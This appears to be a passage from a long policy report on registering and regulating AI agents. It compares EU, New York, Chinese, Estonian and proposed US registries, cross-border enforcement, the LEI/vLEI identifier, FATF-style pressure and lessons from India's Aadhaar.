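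The Act also does not expressly authorize anyone to suspend a model. The Attorney General might be able to get a court order under New York's general law against repeated illegal acts in business. Spangler reported that Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has stronger powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers its AI Office has had since 2 August 2026 over providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The office can demand information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risks and impose fines. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. China's agencies want a similar power to recall agents in sensitive sectors.

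The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined €300 million, more than 800 times a full year of New York's daily fines. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

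The office intends to use its powers gradually. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss problems with a provider, and to turn to formal powers if the dialogues don't work. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order" and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall", 2026).

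*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The attack on Hugging Face had happened four months earlier and lasted days. A regulator can reasonably take months to decide whether to remove a product that millions of people use, but at that pace the office can't stop an agent in the middle of an attack.

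The office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop ways to check claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair and also applies to New York's disclosure statements.

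A recall would also stop thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong, while downloaded copies of the model would keep running. The office could choose a narrower measure, such as requiring a provider to make sub-agents share one spending limit, if it could show that this addressed a risk the Act covers. A few wasted euros would be hard to present as a systemic risk, although the same fault in a model used by millions might qualify. The European Commission calls its thinking on regulating agents "only preliminary".

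Neither office keeps a list of agents, and neither can suspend Marta's agent or lower its cap. A rule like the one for brokers would have to come from a regulator with authority over payments. The regulator could require banks and card networks to offer a limit that covers an agent and all its sub-agents, and to check each payment against it before the money leaves. New York has an unusual opportunity to do this because the department that houses its new AI office also supervises banks. But it mostly supervises state-chartered banks, and the largest American banks generally have federal charters.

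## Can one country's registry reach agents run from another?

A country's registry can reach an agent run from abroad only through someone within the country, such as a bank that refuses the agent's payments or a local branch of its provider. Governments could extend that reach by regulating every company that serves their market, recognising one another's credentials, adopting a common identifier, or founding an international agency. Only the first option works without other countries' help, and it protects residents who buy a company's services better than residents who are harmed by an agent.

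Suppose Jonas, in Germany, asks an agent to book a room in Vietnam for three nights. An American company provides the agent and runs it on a rented server in Malaysia. The agent mistakes slow replies for failures and keeps trying until it has booked all 20 rooms in Lan's guesthouse, which takes no deposits. It cancels 19 of them the night before. At $50 per room per night, Lan loses $2,850.

| Authorities in | Whom they can identify | What they can inspect | Whom they can fine | What they can cut off |
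|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (user) | Jonas, and the provider through him | Jonas's devices and bank records | Jonas, or the provider if European law covers it | The provider's German business |
| United States (provider) | The provider and its customers | The provider's logs and software | The provider | All the provider's agents |
| Malaysia (server) | Whoever rents the server | The server | The data centre's owner | The server, until the provider rents another |
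| Vietnam (victim) | A Malaysian internet address | The guesthouse's own records | Only those with money or offices in Vietnam | The agent's access to Vietnamese websites |

The Vietnamese authorities have the least power to act, though they have the most reason to. A Vietnamese court could order the provider to pay, but an American court would have to agree to enforce the order. Police can request evidence through treaties, but the treaties cover criminal cases, and a badly programmed retry isn't a crime. Treaty requests are also slow. An American presidential review panel estimated in 2013 that foreign requests took about ten months on average, longer than the six months that the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs.

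### Rules for everyone who serves the home market

Germany is better placed because the American company has a customer there. The AI Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must also appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

This works well against companies with European revenue to lose, but less well against others. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million in 2022. The Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024 and complained that the earlier fines didn't seem to have changed the company's conduct.

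China could soon apply the same method to agents if it makes its identity codes mandatory, as it plans to. Foreign companies' agents operating in China might then need a code too, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards.

Neither kind of rule would help Lan much. The American company has no customers in Vietnam, so a rule for companies that serve the Vietnamese market wouldn't apply to it. Vietnam could write a wider rule covering any agent that deals with a Vietnamese business, but it would still have to collect fines from companies abroad. If 60 countries wrote such rules and each registration cost $2,000 a year, a start-up would owe $120,000 a year even if it had no sales.

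### Recognising one another's identities

The EU already requires public offices in each member state to accept electronic identities issued by other member states. Suppose Kadri, an Estonian, needs to use a Portuguese public office's website. The site sends her login request through a Portuguese gateway to an Estonian one. She logs in with her Estonian ID card, and the Estonian gateway returns a signed statement with her name, date of birth and a unique identifier. The Portuguese office never handles her passcodes.

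Each national scheme has a low, substantial or high assurance level. If the Portuguese office asks its own citizens for a "substantial" login, it must also accept logins from any foreign scheme that has completed the EU's notification procedure at that level or above.

The signed statement identifies Kadri but doesn't show that she has authorised any software. Her agent's Estonian code, which begins with 9, would be useless in Lisbon unless the Portuguese system could interpret it and check Estonia's table of mandates.

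The EU's digital identity wallet could help. A 2024 law gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer one. The wallet can hold signed statements about its owner, including powers to represent another person or a company, so a human accountant could use it to prove her mandate abroad. For software agents, GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) calls the wallets a strong foundation that still lacks provable mandates and chains of authority. It also describes a February paper from WE BUILD, a consortium that includes Bosch, Ericsson and Visa Europe. That paper proposes extending the planned business wallets to agents but doesn't yet set out a design.

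Even with a common format, many of Estonia's detailed permissions for tax and customs reporting won't have an exact Portuguese equivalent. Member states could begin with a few permissions that mean the same everywhere, such as viewing a record, preparing a form, or paying up to a fixed amount. Revocations must also take effect in other countries. If Kadri withdraws the mandate on Saturday, the Portuguese office must check with Estonia before it accepts anything on Sunday.

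Mutual recognition also makes every country depend on the most careless issuer. EU members can accept this risk more easily than most because they share laws and a court. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, is attempting a looser version. *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation* (Pitlo, 2026) reports that it signed a digital economy agreement on 14 November that is meant to harmonise rules on recognising digital identities. Vietnam and Malaysia are both members, so Lan might eventually be able to verify a Malaysian company easily, but Jonas and his provider would still be outside the system.

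### One code for companies, many local issuers

Finance has a worldwide identifier that no single country runs. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators and other banks struggled to work out which firms were connected to it. Banking, securities and investment-advice regulators could each give the same American firm a different number, and data vendors sold their own incompatible codes.

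Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed explain in *Collective Action* (2017) why nobody had introduced a common code. It would have benefited almost everyone, but the first firms to adopt it would have borne the costs, and vendors profited from the codes they already sold. A government acting alone would have had to buy and publish a huge database, and other states might not have wanted to rely on it.

The crisis changed the politics, and in November 2011 the G20 group of large economies asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to lead the work, according to GLEIF's *History of the Global LEI System*. The G20 endorsed the board's 35 recommendations in June 2012, and a committee of public authorities took over in January 2013, according to FSB's *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)*.

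The result was the **Legal Entity Identifier** (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other organisations. Local issuers compete on price and check each applicant against local records, in the local language. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) keeps the issuers consistent, and the committee oversees the system. Companies pay for their codes, which anyone can look up for free. The structure resembles ICANN's, except that public authorities have formal oversight. The system did not need a treaty. Couillault and his co-authors, the committee's first chair and vice-chairs, credit a mixture of political agreement, national rules and private contracts.

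Regulators in more than 100 jurisdictions now use the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in reporting, according to *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026). GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counted 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June, which is a small share of the world's companies. The United States, for example, has about 335,000 LEIs and more than 30 million businesses.

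Keeping the records current has been harder than issuing the codes. A company must renew its code every year so that an issuer can check its details again. In June, only 62 per cent of codes were in good standing, and almost 1.2 million had lapsed. The renewal rate was 89.8 per cent in Japan and 2.2 per cent in China.

Legal duties seem to explain much of the difference in lapse rates. LEI Worldwide, which sells the codes, calculated from April figures that 60 per cent had lapsed in the United States and 15 per cent in India. India's central bank ties the codes to continuing banking obligations. LEI Worldwide also suggests that American issuers compete for new customers and neglect renewals. That explanation is less convincing because GLEIF ranks the United States among the least competitive markets for the codes.

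A lapsed code still refers to the right company, but the address may be out of date. Lan's booking system could turn away agents from more than a third of registered companies if it refused every lapsed code, but if it accepted them all, some of her complaints would go to addresses the companies have left.

The system has handled the loss of an issuer better. When the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing codes this spring, another Croatian body took over about 2,200 of them in an orderly transfer, which DigiNotar's customers did not have.

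### Extending the code to agents

An LEI is only an identifier, so GLEIF has added a digital credential, the **vLEI**, that a company or its officers can use to prove who they are. GLEIF's paper on payments proposes extending this to agents. A treasury officer would use her own role credential to issue an "Agent Mandate Credential" to the company's software agent. A second, linked credential would list the agent's limits, such as approved suppliers, a payment ceiling and an end date. A supplier in any country could trace the signatures from the agent to the officer to the company. Just before each payment, a separate program would check conditions that change from day to day, such as sanctions lists.

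This design would carry an agent's delegation across borders along with its identity, which European wallets can't yet do for software. It also lets the company issue and withdraw its agents' credentials without asking an outside registrar each time, which matters if agents last only minutes.

So far, the use of LEIs to identify agents exists mainly in proposals and prototypes. Kech, who runs GLEIF and so has an interest in the code's success, describes a prototype that lets a customer check during a call whether a voice agent belongs to a company. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has tested the vLEI in cross-border finance, according to Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance*. Hood's Internet draft would tie agents to LEIs.

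Jonas couldn't use the system to prove his own authority, because the LEI is not for private individuals. His provider could get an LEI, and Lan could then find the provider's legal name and address within minutes. But GLEIF has no power to inspect the provider or make it pay her.

### An inspectorate for AI

Some researchers want an international body with stronger powers, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency convened by the United Nations. Under the proposal, the United States and China would begin talks immediately, and an initial version of the agency would be in place by 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that such an agency could grow out of AI summits and the network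 of national AI safety institutes. The agency would write standards for safeguards, help countries share the benefits of AI, and carry out inspections.

Nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies this distinction to AI. Inspectors can test correctness by comparing the material at a declared site with the records, and they test completeness by looking for undeclared sites, using satellite images and samples that reveal traces of nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits this system with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s.

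An AI inspector could perhaps confirm that the American company runs the model it declared. Proving that the company has no undeclared agents would be much harder, because a copied program doesn't leave traces in the soil as nuclear material does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also argues that AI capabilities have no physical measure equivalent to a count of centrifuges, and that an inspector may need to be about as capable as the system to judge what it can do.

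Large data centres are more like nuclear plants, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that chip registers, physical inspections and electricity monitoring would closely resemble the IAEA's methods. An agency using them might detect a company secretly training a very large model, but it would probably miss Jonas's agent, which needs only part of one rented server.

The IAEA also depends on states' consent and cannot enforce its findings alone. North Korea left the nuclear treaty after inspectors found the discrepancies, and later tested a bomb. An agreement on AI would face American fears of Chinese espionage and Chinese anger at American chip export limits. Companies might resist too. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

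Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in the city. The aims reported in China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) are cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI, with no mention of inspections or licences.

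It might be more practical to certify countries than to inspect companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries whose AI rules meet its standards, and that its members restrict trade in AI with uncertified countries. Financial regulators have tried similar pressure since 2000.

### Pressure without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no treaty and at first couldn't apply its standards to non-members. It solved this with nine regional bodies whose members agree to follow the standards. The network now covers more than 200 economies, according to Lawfare.

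Assessors review each country's laws and how well they work, and the FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two lists. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) explains that countries on the **grey list** have agreed to fix the problems by a deadline, under closer monitoring. Other countries must impose extra checks on those on the **black list**, but not on those on the grey list. *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, reports that the black list in October contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. That month, four countries left the grey list, and the FATF warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly. The FATF calls on all countries to make their banks end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, which cuts those banks off from foreign payments.

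Researchers disagree on whether the grey list costs countries money. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, used machine learning to estimate the effect. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites a machine-learning study that put the average fall in capital inflows at 7.6 per cent of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* found a much smaller fall, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reran models that had shown a fall in bank flows, and the effect disappeared with fuller data. They also found no effect on portfolio investment.

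The question is hard to settle because listed countries already have weak institutions, which may deter investors anyway. Governments generally tighten their rules after being listed, so the threat may work even if the actual losses are small.

Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that FATF assessments increased the detection of money laundering cases by 31 per cent but had no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. An equivalent list for agents might likewise persuade governments to open registries without reducing the number of harmful agents.

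A list like the FATF's could name countries that let providers run untraceable agents, and banks and cloud companies elsewhere would check those agents more carefully. But a provider in a listed country could hide its location more easily than a bank can, by renting a server in another country such as Malaysia. The checks would therefore have to follow the company behind the agent, which is another reason to want a company identifier like the LEI. Honest start-ups in listed countries would also suffer. The FATF has to remind its members not to cut off whole classes of customers or disrupt humanitarian payments.

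### Taking China's standard abroad

While these institutions remain proposals, China is promoting its agent standard, GB/Z 185, to other countries. CCTV News reported that an English translation was available by July, that Russian and Arabic versions would follow, and that the organisers planned to promote the standard with ASEAN countries.

On 17 July the Cyberspace Administration and other organisations also proposed an international initiative on connecting agents. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, it calls for common identification methods and shared infrastructure that doesn't tie users to one company. The initiative offers developing countries technical, financial and training support, but it isn't binding.

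China has other ways to encourage South-East Asia to adopt its codes. A China–ASEAN centre for AI will train ASEAN officials, according to a speech published by ASEAN (2026). Pitlo notes that Alibaba controls the shopping platform Lazada and that ByteDance owns more than half of Indonesia's Tokopedia. No plan has appeared for those platforms to give agents with Chinese codes easier access, but if they did, many sellers would probably adopt the codes without a government asking them to.

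China is also active in international standards bodies. In October 2025, China Telecom, the state institute CAICT and Japan's national communications institute proposed a roadmap for agent standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (ITU, *Proposal to initiate a new Supplement*, 2025). At the IETF, a draft from Tsinghua University covers how separate networks could accept one another's agent identities (Cui, *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration*, 2026). SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will develop its protocols at home and then propose them as international standards.

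The Western alternatives are less unified, with NIST, the card networks and several IETF drafts each covering part of the problem. The Linux Foundation's group plans to turn experimental protocols into global standards with help from the IETF and W3C, the web's standards body. Geopolitechs reports that the group welcomes Chinese members, and Huawei and Lenovo have joined. The same companies may therefore help write both sets of standards.

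### Would separate systems split the market?

Geopolitechs warns that completely incompatible Chinese and American systems could fragment the market for agents, much as national controls have fragmented the internet. A haulier's agent in Foshan might not be able to accept a booking from Omar's agent in Leeds. Large providers could support both systems, but small ones might have to choose one.

Differences in format are easier to resolve than distrust. With only two systems, one gateway could translate identifiers and descriptions of agents' abilities between them. But a gateway can't make an American bank trust a Chinese registrar's checks, or assure a Chinese vendor that American officials won't read its logs, so two governments could agree on every technical detail and still refuse each other's credentials.

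Geopolitechs argues that some agreement on safety, logging, permissions and risk controls will be necessary even without a single standard. Exchanging complaints and revocations may be the easiest place to start. If a Chinese registrar revoked a stolen key, American relying parties could block it without trusting anything else the registrar had issued. If Lan reported 19 false bookings to a registry in Vietnam, that registry could forward her complaint to whichever registry listed the American company, and she would at least know where to send her bill. Neither registry would have to accept the other's agents.

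## Who would have the right to run such a body, and who would check it?

A registry that can cut an agent off from banks and shops has power over everyone who depends on that agent. It could claim a right to that power because a parliament granted it by statute, because the people affected consented, because its staff have the necessary expertise, or because it gets good results. But a statute doesn't bind foreigners, and consent means little if a firm would lose its customers by refusing. Experts may have interests of their own, and a new body has no results to show.

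Estonia's code would draw its authority from the good record of the country's identity system and, if parliament passes the bill, from a statute. But the system earned that record with people who hold ID cards, and the government allowed only 12 days for comments on software. China relies on state authority and on the expertise of the engineers who drafted its standard. Its plan is weakest when someone disputes a decision, because citizens can't vote the officials out and the courts answer to the Communist Party.

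Warner's register would also have a statute behind it, but the president can now dismiss the regulators who would run it. Drake's registry relies on expertise and consent. Omar could decline to join, but he would have little choice if every wholesaler demanded an identifier. Card networks and web companies can cite contracts and results such as the fall in counterfeit card fraud. Their claim to authority is weakest over outsiders who never agreed to anything, such as the repair shop whose website crashed.

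### A registry that answers to a court

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, concludes that nobody has the standing to issue and revoke identities for agents across the open internet. The technical standards for credentials are mature, but no issuer is widely trusted. A company that runs agents can issue credentials to its own, but has no commercial reason to vouch for anyone else's. People who run agents on their own computers have no issuer. The report suggests that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to bring everyone together, but says none has taken on the job.

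It gives Let's Encrypt as the closest precedent. This non-profit issues free website certificates automatically, and most of the web came to use such certificates without any law requiring it. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain name, which software can do in seconds. It doesn't check who the applicant is, so the precedent better supports a free issuer of credentials than a registry of the people responsible for agents.

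In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) take up the Australian finding and propose a remedy as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Every agent would have a registry entry tied to an identified person or company. The public could search the entries by agent but not by name, and the registrar would hold the names. A government could run the registry itself or accredit a private operator. Either way, the operator would have to be independent of every company that makes or uses agents. It would owe duties of independence, accurate record-keeping and confidentiality to a court or regulator.

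They start from the rule-of-law principle that nobody should judge their own case, and conclude that the companies building agents shouldn't own or run the legal infrastructure that governs them. They compare the registry to company and land registries, whose rules are mostly statutory and don't change to suit one operator's commercial interests.

This remedy solves part of the problem by dividing it into many national problems, which are easier but still need solving. If Australia created such a registry by law, the operator would have a clear right to issue identities there, and a judge could order it to stop favouring a large provider. But that right would end at the border. Blycha and colleagues expect each country to keep its own registry in a shared open format, so Omar's wholesaler in Taiwan could read an Australian entry. Whether the wholesaler should believe the entry would depend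 on how far it trusts Australian courts.

Nooriam, the company that developed the protocols for the shared format, is currently their steward and oversees the specification, conformance testing and certification. A country could replace its registry software and still depend on Nooriam for all three. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over, as the IETF did with the encryption protocol that Netscape had built for its browser. It would be wise to do this before governments adopt the format, while they can still easily refuse it.

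A duty to a court also gives a small firm no guidance on what to do when the registry makes a mistake. Blycha and colleagues list reinstatement and remedy among the legal tests that software should apply to agents, but leave the specification to a later paper.

### A repair firm loses its agent

Suppose Nadia's firm repairs coffee machines and uses an outside provider's AI agent to order parts and book visits. One Monday the agent stops working because a supplier mistook it for a fraudster's agent and reported it. Each working day without it costs the firm £400.

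| Design | Who must give reasons | How quickly the agent can return | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian code | The public authority, under general administrative law | Not yet specified | Possibly the state, if it acted unlawfully |
| Chinese code | Nobody, in the published explanation | When the registrar reactivates the account, with no deadline | Probably Nadia |
| Warner's register | A platform that blocks the agent, to its provider and the FTC | When the provider fixes the fault or wins an appeal, which has no deadline | Probably Nadia |
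| Drake's registry | Nobody, since each supplier decides for itself | When each supplier changes its mind | Nadia |
| Companies and contracts | Whoever the contract or local law says | Within hours, if the company admits its mistake | Usually Nadia, because the terms limit liability |

Nadia is best protected in Estonia, mainly because if she lost the agent, she could still log in to public services with her own ID card, although doing things herself would take longer. Under the October draft, however, she would have had to register the agent in her own name.

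Under Warner's draft, the FTC deregisters providers. If it mistakenly removed Nadia's provider, all of that provider's customers could lose their agents, and it would be up to the provider to contest the decision. Nadia's quickest remedy would be to hire another provider. She would probably get no compensation from the government, because American law generally bars damages claims over an agency's discretionary decisions.

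Nobody could remove her agent from Drake's registry, but a false accusation linked to its permanent identifier could follow it from one supplier to the next. If she enrolled a new agent to escape the accusation, she would also lose the old agent's good record.

Private companies can correct a mistake fastest, but they may have little incentive to explain it. A 2019 European Union regulation addressed a similar problem by requiring online marketplaces to give business users reasons for suspending them, and usually 30 days' notice before closing an account. Governments could apply the same rule to card networks and web companies that keep lists of approved agents.

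An outside review is little help if it takes years. ICANN rejected an application for the .xxx domain in 2007, an independent panel sided with the applicant in 2010, and ICANN approved the domain in 2011. At £400 a day, Nadia would lose about £8,000 in the first month.

A better procedure would give Nadia the reasons at once and reinstate the agent within a day under a low spending limit. Someone uninvolved in the original decision would then make the final decision within ten working days. Compensation needn't be expensive. A fund that collected £3 a year for each of 100,000 agents could cover 750 lost days like hers.

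But a registry that has to pay for wrongful removals, and not for frauds it fails to stop, will hesitate to remove anyone. One solution is to make it pay only from the second day of a wrongful removal, so that it can still act quickly on a credible report.

### The president's power over the FTC

On 29 June 2026, the day Warner published his draft, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law had let a president remove them early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that one, Rebecca Slaughter, was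 told only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Goodman warns that Warner's registration requirement may assume more independence than the FTC now has. Suppose the founder of an agent company pays for advertisements against the president. The president could press the commissioners to deregister the company and replace any who refused. A court could overturn a decision that had no reasonable basis, but a start-up might run out of money first.

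The ruling can also be defended on democratic grounds, since voters can punish a president for a bad regulator but can't punish a commissioner whom nobody may dismiss. That is a good reason to let elected politicians decide how strict the rules should be, but a weaker reason to let them influence whether a particular company has broken them.

Congress has little room to restore the old protection. Chief Justice Roberts left an exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted in National Law Review. A body that only kept a list of AI agents might qualify, though the question would probably end up in court. A body that could refuse or fine applicants almost certainly wouldn't. National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court did not let Trump dismiss a member of the Federal Reserve's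 board, but a software registry is unlikely to get the same treatment as the central bank.

Congress could instead let the FTC investigate providers and bring cases, but require a judge's order for any removal lasting more than a few days. A president could still influence which companies the FTC pursued, but couldn't put one out of business without convincing a court.

### Who pays the certifiers and the registry

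Independence from the president isn't enough if the registry depends on the companies it registers. Warner's draft bars certifiers that rely on one provider for most of their revenue, but every certifier would still have to attract customers. There is good evidence for a stronger remedy, which is to stop companies from choosing their certifiers and paying them directly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. For about half of the 473 factories in an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

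A registry could do the same with certifiers of agents. It would collect a fee from each provider, choose the certifier itself and repeat a sample of the tests. Agents are harder to test than chimneys, so the repeated tests might lead to more honest disagreement, but a certifier would no longer lose business by failing a provider.

Large providers could also capture the registry. If the registry charged a fee for each agent and one company ran 60 per cent of the agents, that company would pay 60 per cent of the budget. It could also afford to send staff to every meeting on the registry's rules. A legal duty to pay the fee would stop the company from threatening to withhold it. Reserving seats for small providers and relying parties would also help, provided the registry paid their expenses, because people like Omar can't easily leave a bicycle shop for a week to attend meetings on key formats.

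### Small developers and anonymous users

Registration costs small developers more per user. If it costs £300 in fees and time, a provider with 10,000 customers spends 3p on each, while a student whose agent has ten users spends £30 on each. Registration is even harder to apply to open-source software. If the student publishes her agent's code and 5,000 strangers run it on their own computers, she can't see what they do with it or stop them, so it makes little sense to hold her responsible for their agents. But if each of the 5,000 has to register, many will ignore the rule or stop using the software.

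The proposals disagree about whether to register agents that nobody is clearly responsible for. Blycha and colleagues would not register an agent whose owner is unclear, and they want organisations to refuse unregistered agents. Drake's May 2026 draft, *Agent Identity Registry*, accepts agents with no responsible human operator, which is much easier for a hobbyist but may leave a victim with nobody to sue. A reasonable compromise would let anyone run an agent that reads and prepares documents, and require a named person only when the agent spends money or signs contracts.

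Registration can also discourage people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone using an agent to look for a refuge from a violent husband or to send documents to a journalist. Blycha and colleagues would keep the person's name out of the public record, but the registrar would still know it. A court could order the registrar to reveal the name, and a thief could steal it.

There is a case for linking agents to people, though. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources report describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. If a shop relied on other agents' reviews, one person with 88 agents could make a dishonest seller look popular. The report recommends giving each person at most one root credential and letting others see which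 agents belong to the same person.

The shop only needs to know that two reviews come from different people, not their names. A system could in principle prove this while giving each site a different identifier for the same person. But somebody would still have to check each person's documents once, and people would have to trust the checker not to keep them.

### Food rations and fingerprints in India

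India's experience with Aadhaar shows what can happen when identity checks are introduced before people are ready for them. Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and more than a billion people have one. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies its use in the eastern state of Jharkhand, where poor households buy subsidised grain from ration shops. Fingerprint checks were meant to stop shopkeepers who recorded fake sales and sold the grain elsewhere.

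The researchers worked with the state government to randomise which sub-districts introduced the checks first. Of 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, 87 went first and the other 45 carried on as before. On average, the checks alone made little difference to how much food households received or how much went missing. But the value of benefits fell by about 10 per cent for the 23 per cent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand.

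In July 2017 the government began using the electronic sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced its deliveries by that amount. Much less grain went missing. But some shopkeepers no longer had the stock their records showed, so their customers went short. Roughly a fifth to a third of the cut came out of what households received. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

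In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, Drèze and colleagues objected that summaries of the study implied an experiment had shown that fingerprint checks reduce theft. They are right that the randomised part did not show this. Theft fell after the later change, which the government did not randomise, so the evidence for that benefit is weaker than the evidence that unlinked households lost food.

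Losing an agent is much less serious than losing food, and Nadia could order her parts by telephone. But the same pattern could easily occur. If a tax office began to refuse unregistered agents when 77 per cent of small firms had registered theirs, almost a quarter of firms would struggle to file. The typical firm would notice nothing, and the office could truthfully report a smooth launch. Officials should count the people they turn away, and keep another way of filing open until that number is very small.

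### How Aadhaar spread

Aadhaar also shows how an identity system can acquire new uses. Enrolment began in 2010 and was officially voluntary, with welfare as the main purpose. By 2017 the government had made the number compulsory for tax returns and had ordered people to link it to their bank accounts and mobile phones.

In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the Aadhaar law by four votes to one but limited its reach. The government could still require the number for welfare and tax. Banks and phone companies could not demand it, and the court struck down the provision that let private companies use it to check identities under a contract. It also cut how long officials could keep records of each check from five years to six months.

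Later changes reopened some of these uses. According to Blycha and colleagues, a 2019 amendment let private bodies use Aadhaar if the customer volunteered it, 2020 rules allowed identity checks for defined purposes, and a 2025 change extended this to private companies with government approval. The court's ban on compulsion has largely survived, but many more organisations can now ask for the number. A voluntary check can become hard to refuse if, for example, a bank opens an account in five minutes with Aadhaar but takes two weeks without it.

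An agent code could spread the same way. Ruth might register one to file her tax return and find a few years later that her landlord, insurer and employer all expect it. The law that creates the code could list its permitted uses and let only parliament add to them. India's government made the 2020 and 2025 changes through rules, which attract far less attention than a new law.
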